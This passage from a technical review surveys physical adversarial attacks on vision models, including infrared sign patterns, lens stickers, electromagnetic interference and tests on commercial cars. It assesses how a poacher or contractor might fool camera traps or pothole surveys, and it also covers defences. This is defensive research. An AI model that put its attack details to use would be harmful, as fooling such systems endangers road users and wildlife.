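where V is the value in ordinary light, R is the red value of the same pixel, and ρ is a factor that differs between colours and shrinks as the surroundings get brighter. If a pixel has a red value of 100, a ρ of 0.8 raises it to 180, but a ρ of 0.1 raises it only to 110. Bright surroundings therefore wash out the pattern.

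The physical tests used ten patterns for each of three goals: a particular wrong label, any wrong label, or no detection. About 1,000 lux of ordinary light fell on the sign. Indoors, every pattern worked. In an outdoor car park, 80% to 100% of the patterns worked, depending on the goal. When the researchers drove past the sign at 10 and 30 kilometres an hour, the attack succeeded in 80% to 99% of frames.

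But 1,000 lux is dim for outdoors, where full daylight usually exceeds 10,000 lux even in the shade. In simulation, the attack weakened well before that point, as these success rates (in per cent) show.

| Goal | 10 lux | 2,000 lux | 3,000 lux | 4,000 lux | 5,000 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign labelled as a chosen speed limit | 76.4 | 69.2 | 57.2 | 15.1 | 1.3 |
| Any wrong label | 95.1 | 93.6 | 89.0 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
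| Sign hidden from Faster R-CNN | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | 91.9 | 56.3 |
| Sign hidden from YOLOv8 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 84.5 |

The simulation may slightly underestimate the attack, which worked better on photographs of signs lit by a real infrared lamp. The attack could hide a sign in light too bright for it to give the sign a chosen label, and the same might be true of potholes. Still, it would probably work poorly against an inspection vehicle that drives in full daylight.

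To design a pattern, the attacker needs confidence scores for many trial images, from either the target model or another one. In digital tests, patterns designed on one classifier fooled a different one in 56% to 77% of cases, and patterns designed on one detector hid signs from another in about 93%.

Zimmer and colleagues also propose a way to detect their attack. Their detector uses a general segmentation model to count the separate shapes in the picture of the sign, and it reports an attack if there are too many, because an infrared pattern adds shapes that ordinary signs lack. On still photographs, its F1 score was 99%. It accepted every normal sign and missed about 2% of the attacks. On pictures from a moving car, the F1 score fell to 85% and the detector missed a quarter of the attacks, probably because distant signs were too small to segment well.

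The researchers set the threshold on the same pictures they used for these scores, and they used a different threshold for the moving car, so the detector might do worse on new pictures. It would also be hard to adapt to roads or woodland, since gravel and leaf litter contain many small shapes even when there is no attack.

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) put a spinning bar of infrared lights in front of a sign. A camera with a long enough exposure records the bar as a bright disc. Across 12 models, the attack often succeeded in every frame at 10 to 20 metres, but in almost none at 5 metres. The models classified nearly all the pictures correctly when the bar spun with its lights off, so the light caused the errors. In five drives towards a sign in an indoor car park, the attack succeeded in 23% to 98% of frames, depending on the model and the drive.

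The exposure has to last for at least one full turn of the bar. At 1/500 of a second, the bar would have to turn 30,000 times a minute, so Kühr and colleagues ruled out bright daylight. The attack's failure at close range would also matter more to someone attacking a road survey than to someone attacking a driverless car. A car that recognises a stop sign only at 5 metres may not stop in time, but survey software can still record a pothole from one clear view at that distance.

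An infrared filter blocks both kinds of attack. In a test by Kühr and colleagues, two models misclassified every picture from an unfiltered camera and none from the same camera with a filter. The filter also makes a camera less sensitive in low light. This is a serious drawback for camera traps, many of which light the scene at night with their own infrared lamp and so have to record infrared. An infrared pattern or glare could affect their pictures without anyone nearby seeing it. This is an inference. A pattern would also be harder to keep aligned with a moving animal than with a sign.

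### Stickers on the lens

A small dot on a lens is far out of focus, so it appears as a faint, blurred blob in every picture. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) modelled the blob as a blend of the scene and the dot's colour:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αγ, with α = α_max · exp(−(D²/r²)^β)

Here x is a pixel's original value, γ is the value of the dot's colour and α is the blob's opacity at that pixel. D is the pixel's distance from the blob's centre, r is the blob's radius, and β sets how sharply its edge fades. If α is 0.3, a dot with a value of 50 changes a pixel value of 200 to 155.

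A sticker on the lens can't reproduce the fine patterns of a digital attack, because below a certain size, a smaller dot produces a fainter blob but not a smaller one. Li and colleagues could therefore choose only the positions and colours of a few blobs. They optimised each arrangement over about a thousand pictures of one kind of object, so that a single sticker would affect any object of that kind seen through the lens. This was a white-box attack on ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet.

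The researchers then filmed a keyboard, a street sign and a coffee mug through printed stickers on the camera lens, making five videos of 1,000 frames each. On average, the classifier gave the correct label in 26.7% of frames and the attacker's chosen label in 52.5%. The study doesn't report how often the classifier labelled these objects correctly without the stickers, but ordinary errors would be unlikely to match the chosen label so often. One attack was easier than it sounds, though, because it made the classifier label a keyboard "space bar", which is part of a keyboard. The study's headline success rate of 49.6% comes from a digital test with ten simulated dots, while the physical stickers had six.

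Combining video frames might give less protection against a lens sticker than against a pattern on the road, because the sticker's blobs stay in the same part of every frame. However, a pothole moves down the picture as the vehicle approaches, so the blobs may not cover it in some frames.

Later work did not need access to the model's weights. In *Adversarial Camera Patch*, Tiliwalidi, Hui and colleagues (2024) put a single translucent strip on the lens to attack a YOLOv5 model trained on Chinese traffic signs. They chose the strip's design using only the detector's labels and confidence scores. The attack succeeded in 78% of frames in one indoor test and 96% in another. For the outdoor test, the paper reports 83.31% in the text and 88.31% in the results table, and does not explain the difference.

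The strip's colour made little difference, which suggests the strip works mainly by obscuring part of the picture. The researchers didn't report results for a strip in a random position, so it's unclear how much the search contributed. They cite a success rate of 42.27% for an earlier white-box attack by Zolfi and colleagues, which also used a translucent patch. The two rates appear to come from different experiments, so they don't show that the black-box method is better.

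Someone who noticed a faint blob would probably mistake it for dust. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) also describes stickers that imitate raindrops, which would look even more ordinary on an outdoor camera.

### Coloured stripes from interference

Electromagnetic interference affects the electronics behind the lens. According to *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2024), the cable between the sensor and the processor can act as an antenna, so a radio signal can corrupt the image data passing through it.

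The damage appears as coloured stripes because each pixel measures only one colour. Rows of green and red pixels alternate with rows of blue and green pixels. *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) explains that many cameras discard a row when an error check fails and fill the gap with the rows that follow. The software then treats blue values as green and green values as red. The colours stay wrong until another lost row realigns the pattern.

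In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025) simulated these stripes on 10,000 driving pictures and tested three models that detect vehicles and mark the drivable road. The table shows how far the models' scores fell, as a percentage of their scores without stripes. The ranges cover different weather, locations and times of day.

| Stripes per picture | Vehicle detection | Drivable area |
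|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 8–22% | 1–3% |
| 7–12 | 34–53% | 5–8% |
| 13–20 | 56–71% | 11–14% |

The models still marked most of the road even when they missed many of the vehicles. Potholes and cracks are small compared with the road, so their detection would probably worsen more like vehicle detection than road detection.

To check the simulation, Liao and colleagues compared it with 300 pictures taken under real interference. They found no significant difference between simulated and real interference in how much each lowered the scores of about a dozen detectors. This is reassuring but doesn't prove that the effects are equal, since a comparison of so few detectors could miss a modest difference.

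Distance is a major obstacle for the attacker. In laboratory tests, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, 2026) found that the stripes disappeared when the antenna was 20 centimetres from the sensor. Stronger equipment might reach further, but too much power can damage the camera.

The same study proposes a detector that uses pixels at the sensor's edge that never receive light. Their values should stay nearly constant, so a sudden change suggests interference. The best version had an AUC of 0.996, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen attacked picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one 99.6% of the time. Most cameras don't give users access to these pixels, so the researchers imitated them by covering ordinary ones.

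Interference can also enter before the sensor converts its signal to digital data. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such interference to produce rainbow-like colours that misled object detectors. Digital error checks don't detect the change because the data are already wrong when the checks begin.

### Who can reach the camera

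None of these experiments used a camera trap, a road inspection vehicle or a species app, so what follows is inference from how those systems work.

Anyone who finds an unattended camera trap can touch its lens, but a poacher could hide just as well by covering the camera, turning it towards a tree or stealing it, none of which requires knowledge of the model. Someone close enough to cause stripes in the image could also cover the lens. A poacher who approaches the camera for any of these purposes risks being photographed first and having the picture sent, as has happened with some stolen cameras.

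A camera with a sticker on its lens keeps sending pictures that look almost normal, whereas a covered camera sends black pictures or none, which may bring staff out to check it. The sticker could therefore help someone who wants to hide for months, but a poacher who needs only one night would gain little by using it instead of a cover.

Covering or stealing a camera also can't produce a false alert. At the Kenyan site where an elephant alert automatically operates a water valve, an attacker who wanted to trigger the valve would need the system to report an elephant. A sticker might work in principle, but a photograph of an elephant in front of the lens would be easier to try.

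An inspection vehicle is harder to reach because it is usually on the road with an inspector or parked at a depot. An employee could get to the camera more easily than an outsider. Covering or moving it would spoil the footage from the whole route, and the inspector would probably notice. A sticker on the lens that hid only potholes would be harder to notice, since the software would still report cracks and faded markings. But it would affect every street on the route, which is more than a contractor hiding one bad repair needs. A smear of dirt on the lens might do similar damage and look accidental.

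An attacker who shines light on the road does not need to reach the vehicle, but has to know when it will pass, and daylight may wash out the pattern.

A phone usually stays with its owner, who would probably wipe a marked lens. Most phones' main cameras also filter out infrared light. Covering or stealing the phone would only stop the owner from taking a picture, which doesn't help someone who wants a wrong identification. Owners who want to submit a false record don't need to tamper with the lens, because they can choose or edit the photograph.

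## Attacks tested on commercial systems

Most of the attacks described so far targeted models that the researchers had downloaded or trained themselves. Companies usually keep the models in their products secret, and their software may combine many detections before showing a result. The best evidence on how attacks work under these conditions comes from cars that read traffic signs.

### Published attacks on four cars

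In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Earlier researchers had tested such attacks on at most one commercial model. The four cars come from a list of five (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), but the researchers don't say which result belongs to which car.

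The three attacks were the sticker attack that Eykholt and colleagues had redesigned for detectors, an attack by Zhao and colleagues, and another that Jia and colleagues published in 2022. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the authors. The rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better on the models the attacks were designed for.

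The researchers knew nothing about the cars' software, so they designed each attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on it also working on the cars. They stuck the printed patterns on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, both on the roof of a car park, then drove towards them at 5 mph in bright sun. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limits, and one, which the study calls C2, read both. Three attacks, two detectors and five sign-reading functions made 30 combinations, and the researchers tested each one three times.

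An attack counted as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Drivers need a stop sign displayed before the car reaches it and a speed limit displayed just as the car passes the sign, since the new limit starts there. All the cars displayed the ordinary signs on every run.

The attack succeeded on all three runs in 2 of the 30 combinations and failed on all three in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average in the original papers of 51.6% against unfamiliar models.

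| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Car functions defeated by the YOLOv5 version | Car functions defeated by the Faster R-CNN version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The only two successes were against the stop-sign reader in car C2. No attack worked on the same car's speed-limit reader. The attack with the best published transfer rate failed in every test, although Jia and colleagues had reported fooling a commercial car with it.

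The 6.67% average combines very different results. For most functions, no attack worked, but C2 missed the stop sign every time under two of the six attacks. The average is therefore not the chance that a sticker will work on any given drive, and a company that knew only the average could not tell whether its own product was like C2.

Three runs are also very few. If an attack fails all three times, its true success rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. Wang and colleagues reply that each run gives the car many chances to read the sign, and that the three results never differed. More runs would have taken so long that the light would have changed. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. But they count every car sold by all five brands, including the brand they didn't test, and assume that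 one model represents its whole brand.

### A sign that the car remembers

While investigating why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed its position, however long that took. The researchers call this spatial memorisation. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved, on every run, as though the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking software, which follows an object from frame to frame, drops a lost object within about three seconds.

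Hiding a sign is much harder when the car stores the signs it detects. A single correct detection during the approach defeats the attack, even if the pattern works the rest of the way. Storage makes appearing attacks easier, because the car also stores a false sign that it detects only briefly.

However, memory doesn't explain which functions failed. Two attacks defeated C2's stop-sign reader even though it has a memory, while the car that reads only stop signs showed no such memory and resisted all six. The cars' detection models must therefore differ in ways that matter at least as much. Wang and colleagues suggest that some manufacturers may use older models or tune them to avoid false alarms, which could make signs easier to hide, but they couldn't inspect the software to check.

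### Twenty frames in a row

A simplified example shows how much difference a memory can make. Suppose that a camera takes 20 frames of an object, that the software remembers anything it detects once, and that the frames are independent, so success in one doesn't affect the chance of success in the next. A hiding attack that works on 90% of frames has to work 20 times in a row:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

It succeeds about 12% of the time. An appearing attack that works on only 10% of frames has to work just once:

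1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The attack succeeds about 88% of the time. Frame-by-frame tests can make a nearly useless attack look strong or a reliable one look weak.

Real frames aren't independent, so 20 of them may amount to only a few separate chances. The table shows what happens if the frames fall into groups of equal size and the attack succeeds on either every frame in a group or none.

| Separate chances in 20 frames | Hiding attack that works on 90% of frames | Appearing attack that works on 10% of frames |
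|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 88% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |

This kind of correlation helps hiding attacks and hurts appearing attacks. But a pattern can also fail at the same distance on every drive, which has the opposite effect. If a hiding attack always works in 18 of the 20 frames and always fails in the two nearest ones, it works on 90% of frames, but the software detects the object on every pass. If an appearing attack always works in the same two frames and only in those, it works on 10% of frames but succeeds on every pass. Predicting the result for a whole pass therefore requires knowing where the failures occur as well as how many there are.

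### Scoring a whole approach

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two new measures. They divide the approach to a sign into n distance ranges and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each one, fᵢ for a hiding attack and gᵢ for an appearing attack. They then estimate the success rate for the whole approach:

hiding = ∏ fᵢ^(m/n)

appearing = 1 − ∏ (1 − gᵢ)^(m/n)

The symbol ∏ means the values for all the ranges are multiplied together. The car has m = d/(vt) chances to memorise the sign, where d is the distance at which it can first detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to memorise what it detects. The formulas treat the frames within each chance as a single trial and the chances as independent, so they fall between the extremes in the table above.

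If a hiding attack and an appearing attack have the same success rate in every range, the appearing attack does at least as well over the whole approach, because it needs to succeed only once while the hiding attack must succeed at every chance. With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, the hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and the appearing attack about 97%.

The researchers then printed the three hiding attacks and tested them outdoors on stop signs, at distances of up to 30 metres. They ran each attack against the model it was designed for and six other research models. The table gives success rates in per cent.

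| Attack | Designed-for model, frames | Designed-for model, whole approach | Unfamiliar models, frames | Unfamiliar models, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

The attack by Eykholt and colleagues shows why the rates fall so far. Against the model it was designed to fool, it hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. A car that remembers the signs it detects would almost certainly have read this one at close range. Oddly, over the whole approach, the attack did better against unfamiliar models than against the one it was designed to fool. This may be because it fooled a few of the six models at nearly every distance, which an average over all six would conceal.

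The new measure also explains much of the gap between the published rates and the results on the cars. On the unfamiliar research models, the three attacks succeeded on an average of 39.1% of frames but only 12.6% of whole approaches. The comparable figure for the cars is 16.7%, or 2 successes in 12 stop-sign combinations. The cars' stop-sign readers may therefore be no more robust than research models scored the same way, although 12 combinations are too few to be sure.

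The correction goes the other way for appearing attacks. Frame by frame, the hiding attack by Zhao and colleagues worked almost three times as often as their appearing attack against the model they were designed for. Over a whole approach, the appearing attack succeeded more often, at 87.6% compared with 45.1%. Against models they were not designed for, the rates were 64.2% and 12.4%. Wang and colleagues also tested the nested pattern that Zhao and colleagues invented to make appearing attacks work at more distances. Adding it to another team's appearing attack clearly raised the share of successful frames, but the rate for the whole approach only rose from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler pattern already worked at some distance on nearly every approach. These figures are predictions from research models, since the researchers did not try appearing attacks on the four cars.

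The whole-approach figures depend heavily on t, the time a car needs to memorise a sign. One second was enough for the three cars with a memory, but the researchers did not test shorter times. At 30 miles an hour, the formula gives the attack by Eykholt and colleagues a success rate against its own model of about 15% if t is one second and about 2% if it is half a second. The published 6.6% is an average over three speeds and 20 assumed values of t.

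Speed matters just as much, and the car park drives were slow. A car covers the last 30 metres in about 13 seconds at 5 miles an hour, but in just over two seconds at 30. If t is one second and an attack works on 90% of the system's chances to detect the sign, it would hide the sign on 24% of the slow approaches but on 79% of the fast ones. Some of the attacks that failed in the car park might therefore do better on a real road.

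*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) similarly concludes that frame-by-frame tests alone can't show how robust a whole security camera system is.

### Repeated views of one place

A car usually has to read a sign in a single approach. Survey vehicles return to the same place and camera traps stay there, so an attack on either may have to work many times.

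The closest experiment used satellite pictures. In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier that labels places by their use, such as "hospital" or "crop field". They chose 66 places with at least eight clear pictures each, taken at different times, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. They designed a square patch for each place and pasted it digitally into every picture, as though it lay on the ground. The attack was white-box and aimed for a particular wrong label. They designed one version of the patch from a single picture of the place and another from four. The table gives the results as percentages of pictures.

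| Width of patch | One picture, chosen label | One picture, any wrong label | Four pictures, chosen label | Four pictures, any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 11.9 | 38.1 | 31.3 | 51.7 |
| 40 m | 15.5 | 43.2 | 44.5 | 61.5 |
| 50 m | 19.2 | 50.8 | 53.1 | 67.3 |

Designing the patch from four pictures instead of one more than doubled the success rate for the chosen label. But the rates seem to include the pictures used to design the patch. A patch that worked only on those could succeed in up to one picture in eight (12.5%) with the single-picture design and up to four in eight (50%) with the four-picture design. The measured rates are close to these figures, so they are weak evidence that the patches worked on new pictures. In one example, a patch caused an error in one picture of a helipad but not in a very similar picture of the same place. The study also didn't test a plain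 patch for comparison, so some of the "any wrong label" errors may simply come from covering the middle of the scene.

The following points about road surveys and camera traps are inferences. A pothole may be easier to hide than a stop sign on a single pass. A survey vehicle traveling at 30 miles an hour records about 30 frames of the pothole in only about 1.1 seconds, so those frames might provide only one or two separate chances to detect it.

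A pothole is harder to hide over several surveys because the light, the weather and the vehicle's position in the lane change, a pattern on the road wears away, and the pothole grows. If an attack hid a pothole on 90% of passes and the passes were independent, the pothole would stay unrecorded through four surveys about 66% of the time.

That calculation assumes that the software keeps a pothole on record until someone repairs it, as the cars keep a sign in memory until they pass it. Software that uses only the latest survey would drop the pothole whenever the attack worked, so the attacker would have a 90% chance of success each time. The iWatchRoad server described earlier works somewhat like this when it removes markers from repaired roads. Keeping potholes on record until they are repaired protects against hiding, but a false pothole would also stay on record until someone checked it.

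Many camera traps take a burst of pictures each time an animal passes. The alert program that Fergus describes emails staff about any picture with a confident match, so someone who wanted to hide an animal would have to prevent a confident match in every picture. If an attack worked on 90% of pictures and the results were independent, it would succeed against a burst of three 73% of the time. But pictures taken within a second or two show nearly the same pose, so the rate would probably be closer to 90%. An animal that returns on other nights gives the camera more useful chances to identify it than a longer burst would.

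If an attack changes the label instead of hiding the animal, the classifier may give different labels to pictures in the same burst. The result depends on whether the software uses the first, last, most confident or most common label. Wang and colleagues point out the same uncertainty for attacks that make a classifier mistake one traffic sign for another. When a person submits a single photograph to a species app, no other images can offset an error, so the single-image success rates in earlier sections apply more directly.

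### RAND's assessment

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the US Department of Defense, examines whether an enemy could practically use adversarial attacks to hide a valuable object from surveillance. The report draws on research up to 2022 and concludes that such attacks pose less risk to the department than academic work implies. An attacker needs a lot of knowledge about the target system, and simpler methods are often cheaper and more effective.

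The researchers designed printed patches with full knowledge of the three detectors, fixed them to a Jeep, and filmed it from a drone as it drove through the desert. The patches reduced detection to nearly zero in digital tests, but in the desert they interfered only at some heights and stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Even when they interfered, they did not always hide the Jeep. In one example, the detector drew boxes around two separate objects instead of one, a mistake that would still send a road repair crew to the right place if a pothole detector made it.

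The evidence from the drone is limited because Zhang and colleagues give example pictures but no success rates for the physical test, and one of the detectors often labelled the Jeep a building without any patch. They also calculate that a patch might have to be as large as a football field to mislead an aircraft far away, but this matters less for roads because a dashboard camera passes within a few metres of a pothole.

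Their argument about repeated frames applies more widely. Even if an attack worked on 99% of frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would still detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds if errors were independent, which would be often enough to follow its movements. As in the 20-frame example, correlated frames would lengthen the gaps between detections. A survey vehicle has a pothole in view for little more than a second, so it might not detect the pothole at all.

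A separate digital test suggests that keeping a model secret gives only modest protection. Zhang and colleagues attacked a small classifier that was right on 73% of unaltered pictures. An attacker with full knowledge of the model lowered its accuracy to 8%, and one who had neither the training data nor the model's design lowered it to 18%. The pictures were only 32 pixels wide and the attack could alter every pixel, so not knowing the model would probably hinder a physical attacker much more. The researchers also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the original papers had shown only their best examples.

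Combining observations badly can be dangerous even without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep those positions. A wildlife or road-defect system that discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed could lose track of the object in the same way, and an attacker would only have to make the label unstable.

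### What human reviewers see

Zhang and colleagues analysed a scenario in which people reviewed only what the software had detected, because there was too much footage to watch. Councils have the same reason to work this way. In the West Sussex trial, for example, inspectors check the software's findings, which lets them correct false detections but not missed ones.

Suppose a district has 1,000 potholes, and the software reports 850 of them along with 300 false detections. A perfect reviewer would delete all 300, raising precision from 74% to 100%. Recall would stay at 85%, because the reviewer never sees the 150 missed potholes. If an attack hid another 50, recall would fall to 80%, and the reviewer would see only a slightly shorter list.

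Human review makes appearing attacks much less useful to someone who wants a false report to lead to a repair, because a printed pattern that the software detects as a pothole wouldn't look like one to an inspector. A painted shape that also fools people might pass review, at least until a crew arrived. Review comes too late where the software acts before anyone looks, as with the water valve at the Kenyan site.

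Filling the queue with false detections could still waste reviewers' time. Checking 10,000 of them at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours. Zhang and colleagues note that too many false alarms could overwhelm staff and force them to ignore the system, but did not test this.

To find hidden defects, someone has to look at places where the software reported nothing. An inspector in the vehicle does this to some extent, as do residents who complain. A council could also check a random sample of pictures without detections. This would reveal a widespread failure, such as a marked lens, but would probably miss an individual hidden pothole, because checking 1% of the road gives about a 1% chance of including that spot.

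Figures from Dallas give an idea of how much staff review can filter out, although the city's system looks for problems with properties rather than road defects, and nobody has reported an attack on it. Cameras on rubbish trucks take still pictures from the street, and software looks for visible conditions such as debris and illegal dumping (City of Dallas, *Dallas City Council Approves the Use of Innovative AI Technology*, 2025). According to *Dallas AI blight score* (Popular AI, 2026), the software had flagged more than 21,000 properties by 1 September 2026, and the city had sent roughly 1,800 courtesy notices after staff review.

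That is about one notice for every twelve flagged properties, but the other eleven weren't necessarily false detections. Staff may have judged some problems too minor for a notice or not yet reached them. By 18 September, the city had issued almost 4,000 notices and 57 citations, according to *AI-powered cameras on Dallas trash trucks result in almost 4,000 notices* (Brown, 2026). Unless the two reports count different kinds of notice, the total more than doubled in under three weeks, which suggests that many properties had been waiting for a decision.

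The Dallas software also gives each flagged property a score from 1 to 4, which staff can use to decide what to look at first. An attacker might not need to hide a problem completely, because lowering its score could leave it at the bottom of a long queue. Axios' *Huntsville eyes AI, truck cameras to fight blight* (2025) describes a plan in Alabama to use the same company's software, which might later monitor potholes as well.

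### Deployed road and species systems

Nobody seems to have published a test of a physical attack on a deployed road-defect or species-identification system. The closest evidence is the results from the four cars, which aren't enough to predict how any particular product would perform. They suggest that a pattern designed on a public model will usually fail against a secret one, though in occasional cases it may work every time.

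Testing an attack beforehand would help an attacker find those exceptions. Someone who wants to fool a car can rent the same model and test stickers on it in private, as Wang and colleagues did, but an attacker usually can't test a council's pothole software this way. He would have to put his pattern on the road and wait to see whether a repair crew came. He would learn little from that, since crews also respond to complaints and leave some recorded potholes for months. A public map such as iWatchRoad's would give him a clearer result after each survey.

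## Field errors without an attacker

Road and species classifiers make many mistakes even when no one is attacking them. Measuring an attack requires knowing this baseline error rate, because only errors above it can be due to the attack. For example, if a detector misses 30% of potholes on an ordinary drive and 44% after someone tampers with the road, the tampering hid 14 of every 100 potholes, or a fifth of the 70 that the detector would otherwise have found. Attributing the full 44% to the tampering would overstate its effect about threefold.

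An attacker can also learn from ordinary errors. If wet tarmac confuses a model, pouring water on the road might work as well as a pattern that took days to optimise, and would look much less suspicious.

### Camera traps in new places

Many of these errors come from distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it classifies in use. Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona measured its effect in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), using pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from some of the cameras, then tested it on new pictures from those cameras and on pictures from the others. It misclassified about 19% of the new pictures from the training cameras and about 41% of those from the other cameras. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to about 8% and 20%, but the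 rate for the other cameras was still more than double.

A camera trap photographs the same rocks and bushes thousands of times. If most of the animals that pass one camera are coyotes, a model can do well in training by associating those bushes with coyotes, but that association doesn't help it identify coyotes elsewhere. Beery and her co-authors gave the example of classifiers that recognised cows in a pasture but not reliably on a beach. When researchers pasted seals onto new backgrounds, the seal detector described earlier also did worst on beaches.

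Someone could cause errors without covering a camera trap's lens by turning the camera a few degrees, because the model might misclassify animals against a partly new background. Nobody seems to have tested this. The effect would probably be smaller than that of moving the camera to a new site, because the light, vegetation and local animals would stay the same.

### The same camera months later

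Newer models learn from far more pictures. BioCLIP 2, a CLIP-like model specialised in living things, can recognise more than 800,000 species. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested it on 546 camera traps, each with pictures spanning at least six months. Without further training, it scored above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162.

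The scores are averages over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. The task was easier than real fieldwork because the researchers gave the model a list of the species to expect at each camera and kept only pictures in which a separate detector had found an animal with a confidence above 0.8. Animals the detector missed don't count as errors.

The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on labelled pictures from the site. Jeon and colleagues tried this on 20 of the cameras, dividing each camera's pictures into periods of about a month. They trained the model on all the pictures up to the end of one period and tested it on those from the next, as a conservation group would have to do.

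| Model | Average score at 20 cameras (%) |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without retraining | 75.8 |
| Ordinary retraining on past pictures | 53.2 |
| Improved retraining on past pictures | 82.2 |
| Improved retraining on pictures from all periods | 90.4 |

Ordinary retraining made the model worse at all 20 cameras. At one camera, the score fell from 66.0% to 11.4%. The last row is a best case that nobody could achieve in use, because its training data includes pictures from the future.

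One cause is that a few species dominate. On average, the two most common species at a camera made up about 71% of its pictures, so a retrained model learns to favour them. The improved method counteracts this with a different training loss:

L = −log [ n_y · exp(s_y) / Σ n_c · exp(s_c) ]

Here s_c is the model's raw score for species c, n_c is the number of training pictures of that species, and y is the correct species. Suppose a site has 4,500 pictures of deer and 49 of foxes. During training, the formula multiplies the deer's exponentiated score by 4,500 and the fox's by 49. To make "fox" the more probable answer, the model has to raise the fox's raw score at least 4.5 above the deer's, because ln(4,500/49) ≈ 4.5. After training, the program leaves out the multipliers, but the boost to the fox's raw score remains. The improved method also trains only a small set of added weights, which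 protects what the model had already learned.

The paper states that this method consistently beats the original model, but in its results the method did worse at 5 of the 20 cameras. A group that follows good advice when updating its software can therefore still lose accuracy.

The other cause is change at the site itself. Vegetation grows, snow falls, and animals migrate. To measure the change in species, Jeon and colleagues took each species' share of the pictures, p, and added up the differences between one period j and the next:

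shift = Σ |p_c,j − p_c,j+1|

They then averaged this shift over all successive periods. If deer go from 70% of the pictures to 40% and foxes from 30% to 60%, the shift is 0.6. The measure ranges from 0 (no change) to 2 (complete replacement of species). The study's two examples scored 0.12 and 0.77.

A drop in accuracy from one month to the next is therefore normal at many sites and gives little reason to suspect an attack. The model's confidence doesn't help much either, since Jeon and colleagues found that average confidence at a camera was only moderately related to accuracy there.

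### Photographs that fool a model unaltered

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues collected ordinary photographs that classifiers get badly wrong, and called them "natural adversarial examples" in a 2019 paper of that name. The term is slightly misleading, because nobody altered the photographs. The researchers downloaded pictures of things in 200 of ImageNet's categories from iNaturalist, the photo site Flickr and a search engine. They discarded those that a standard classifier, ResNet-50, labelled correctly, then picked out clear pictures from the rest by hand. The resulting set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs. ResNet-50 labelled a fox squirrel in one of them as a sea lion and a dragonfly in another as a manhole cover, both with 99% confidence.

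Because the photographs were selected for being misclassified, they don't show how common such errors are. A classifier that is right 95% of the time gets 7,500 of every 150,000 photographs wrong, and it would score zero on a collection of only those. More surprisingly, DenseNet-121, another network that was not used in the selection, labelled only about 2% of the photographs correctly. Different networks trained on ImageNet evidently shared many weaknesses, so a scene that an attacker found to mislead one model might also mislead another.

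Later models classify most of ImageNet-A correctly. In 2021, OpenAI reported that CLIP scored 77.1% on it, compared with 2.7% for ResNet-101, an older network that did equally well on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Google's CoCa reached 90.2% in 2022, and the strongest current models probably do at least as well. But the photographs were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, and newer models make mistakes of their own. If researchers filtered new pictures against CoCa, they would get a set that CoCa got entirely wrong.

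Accuracy on unusual photographs also doesn't protect a model from a deliberate attack. CLIP models do well on ImageNet-A, yet Xing and colleagues made CLIP misclassify almost every pet by changing each pixel value by at most one level.

### A general-purpose model in Colombia

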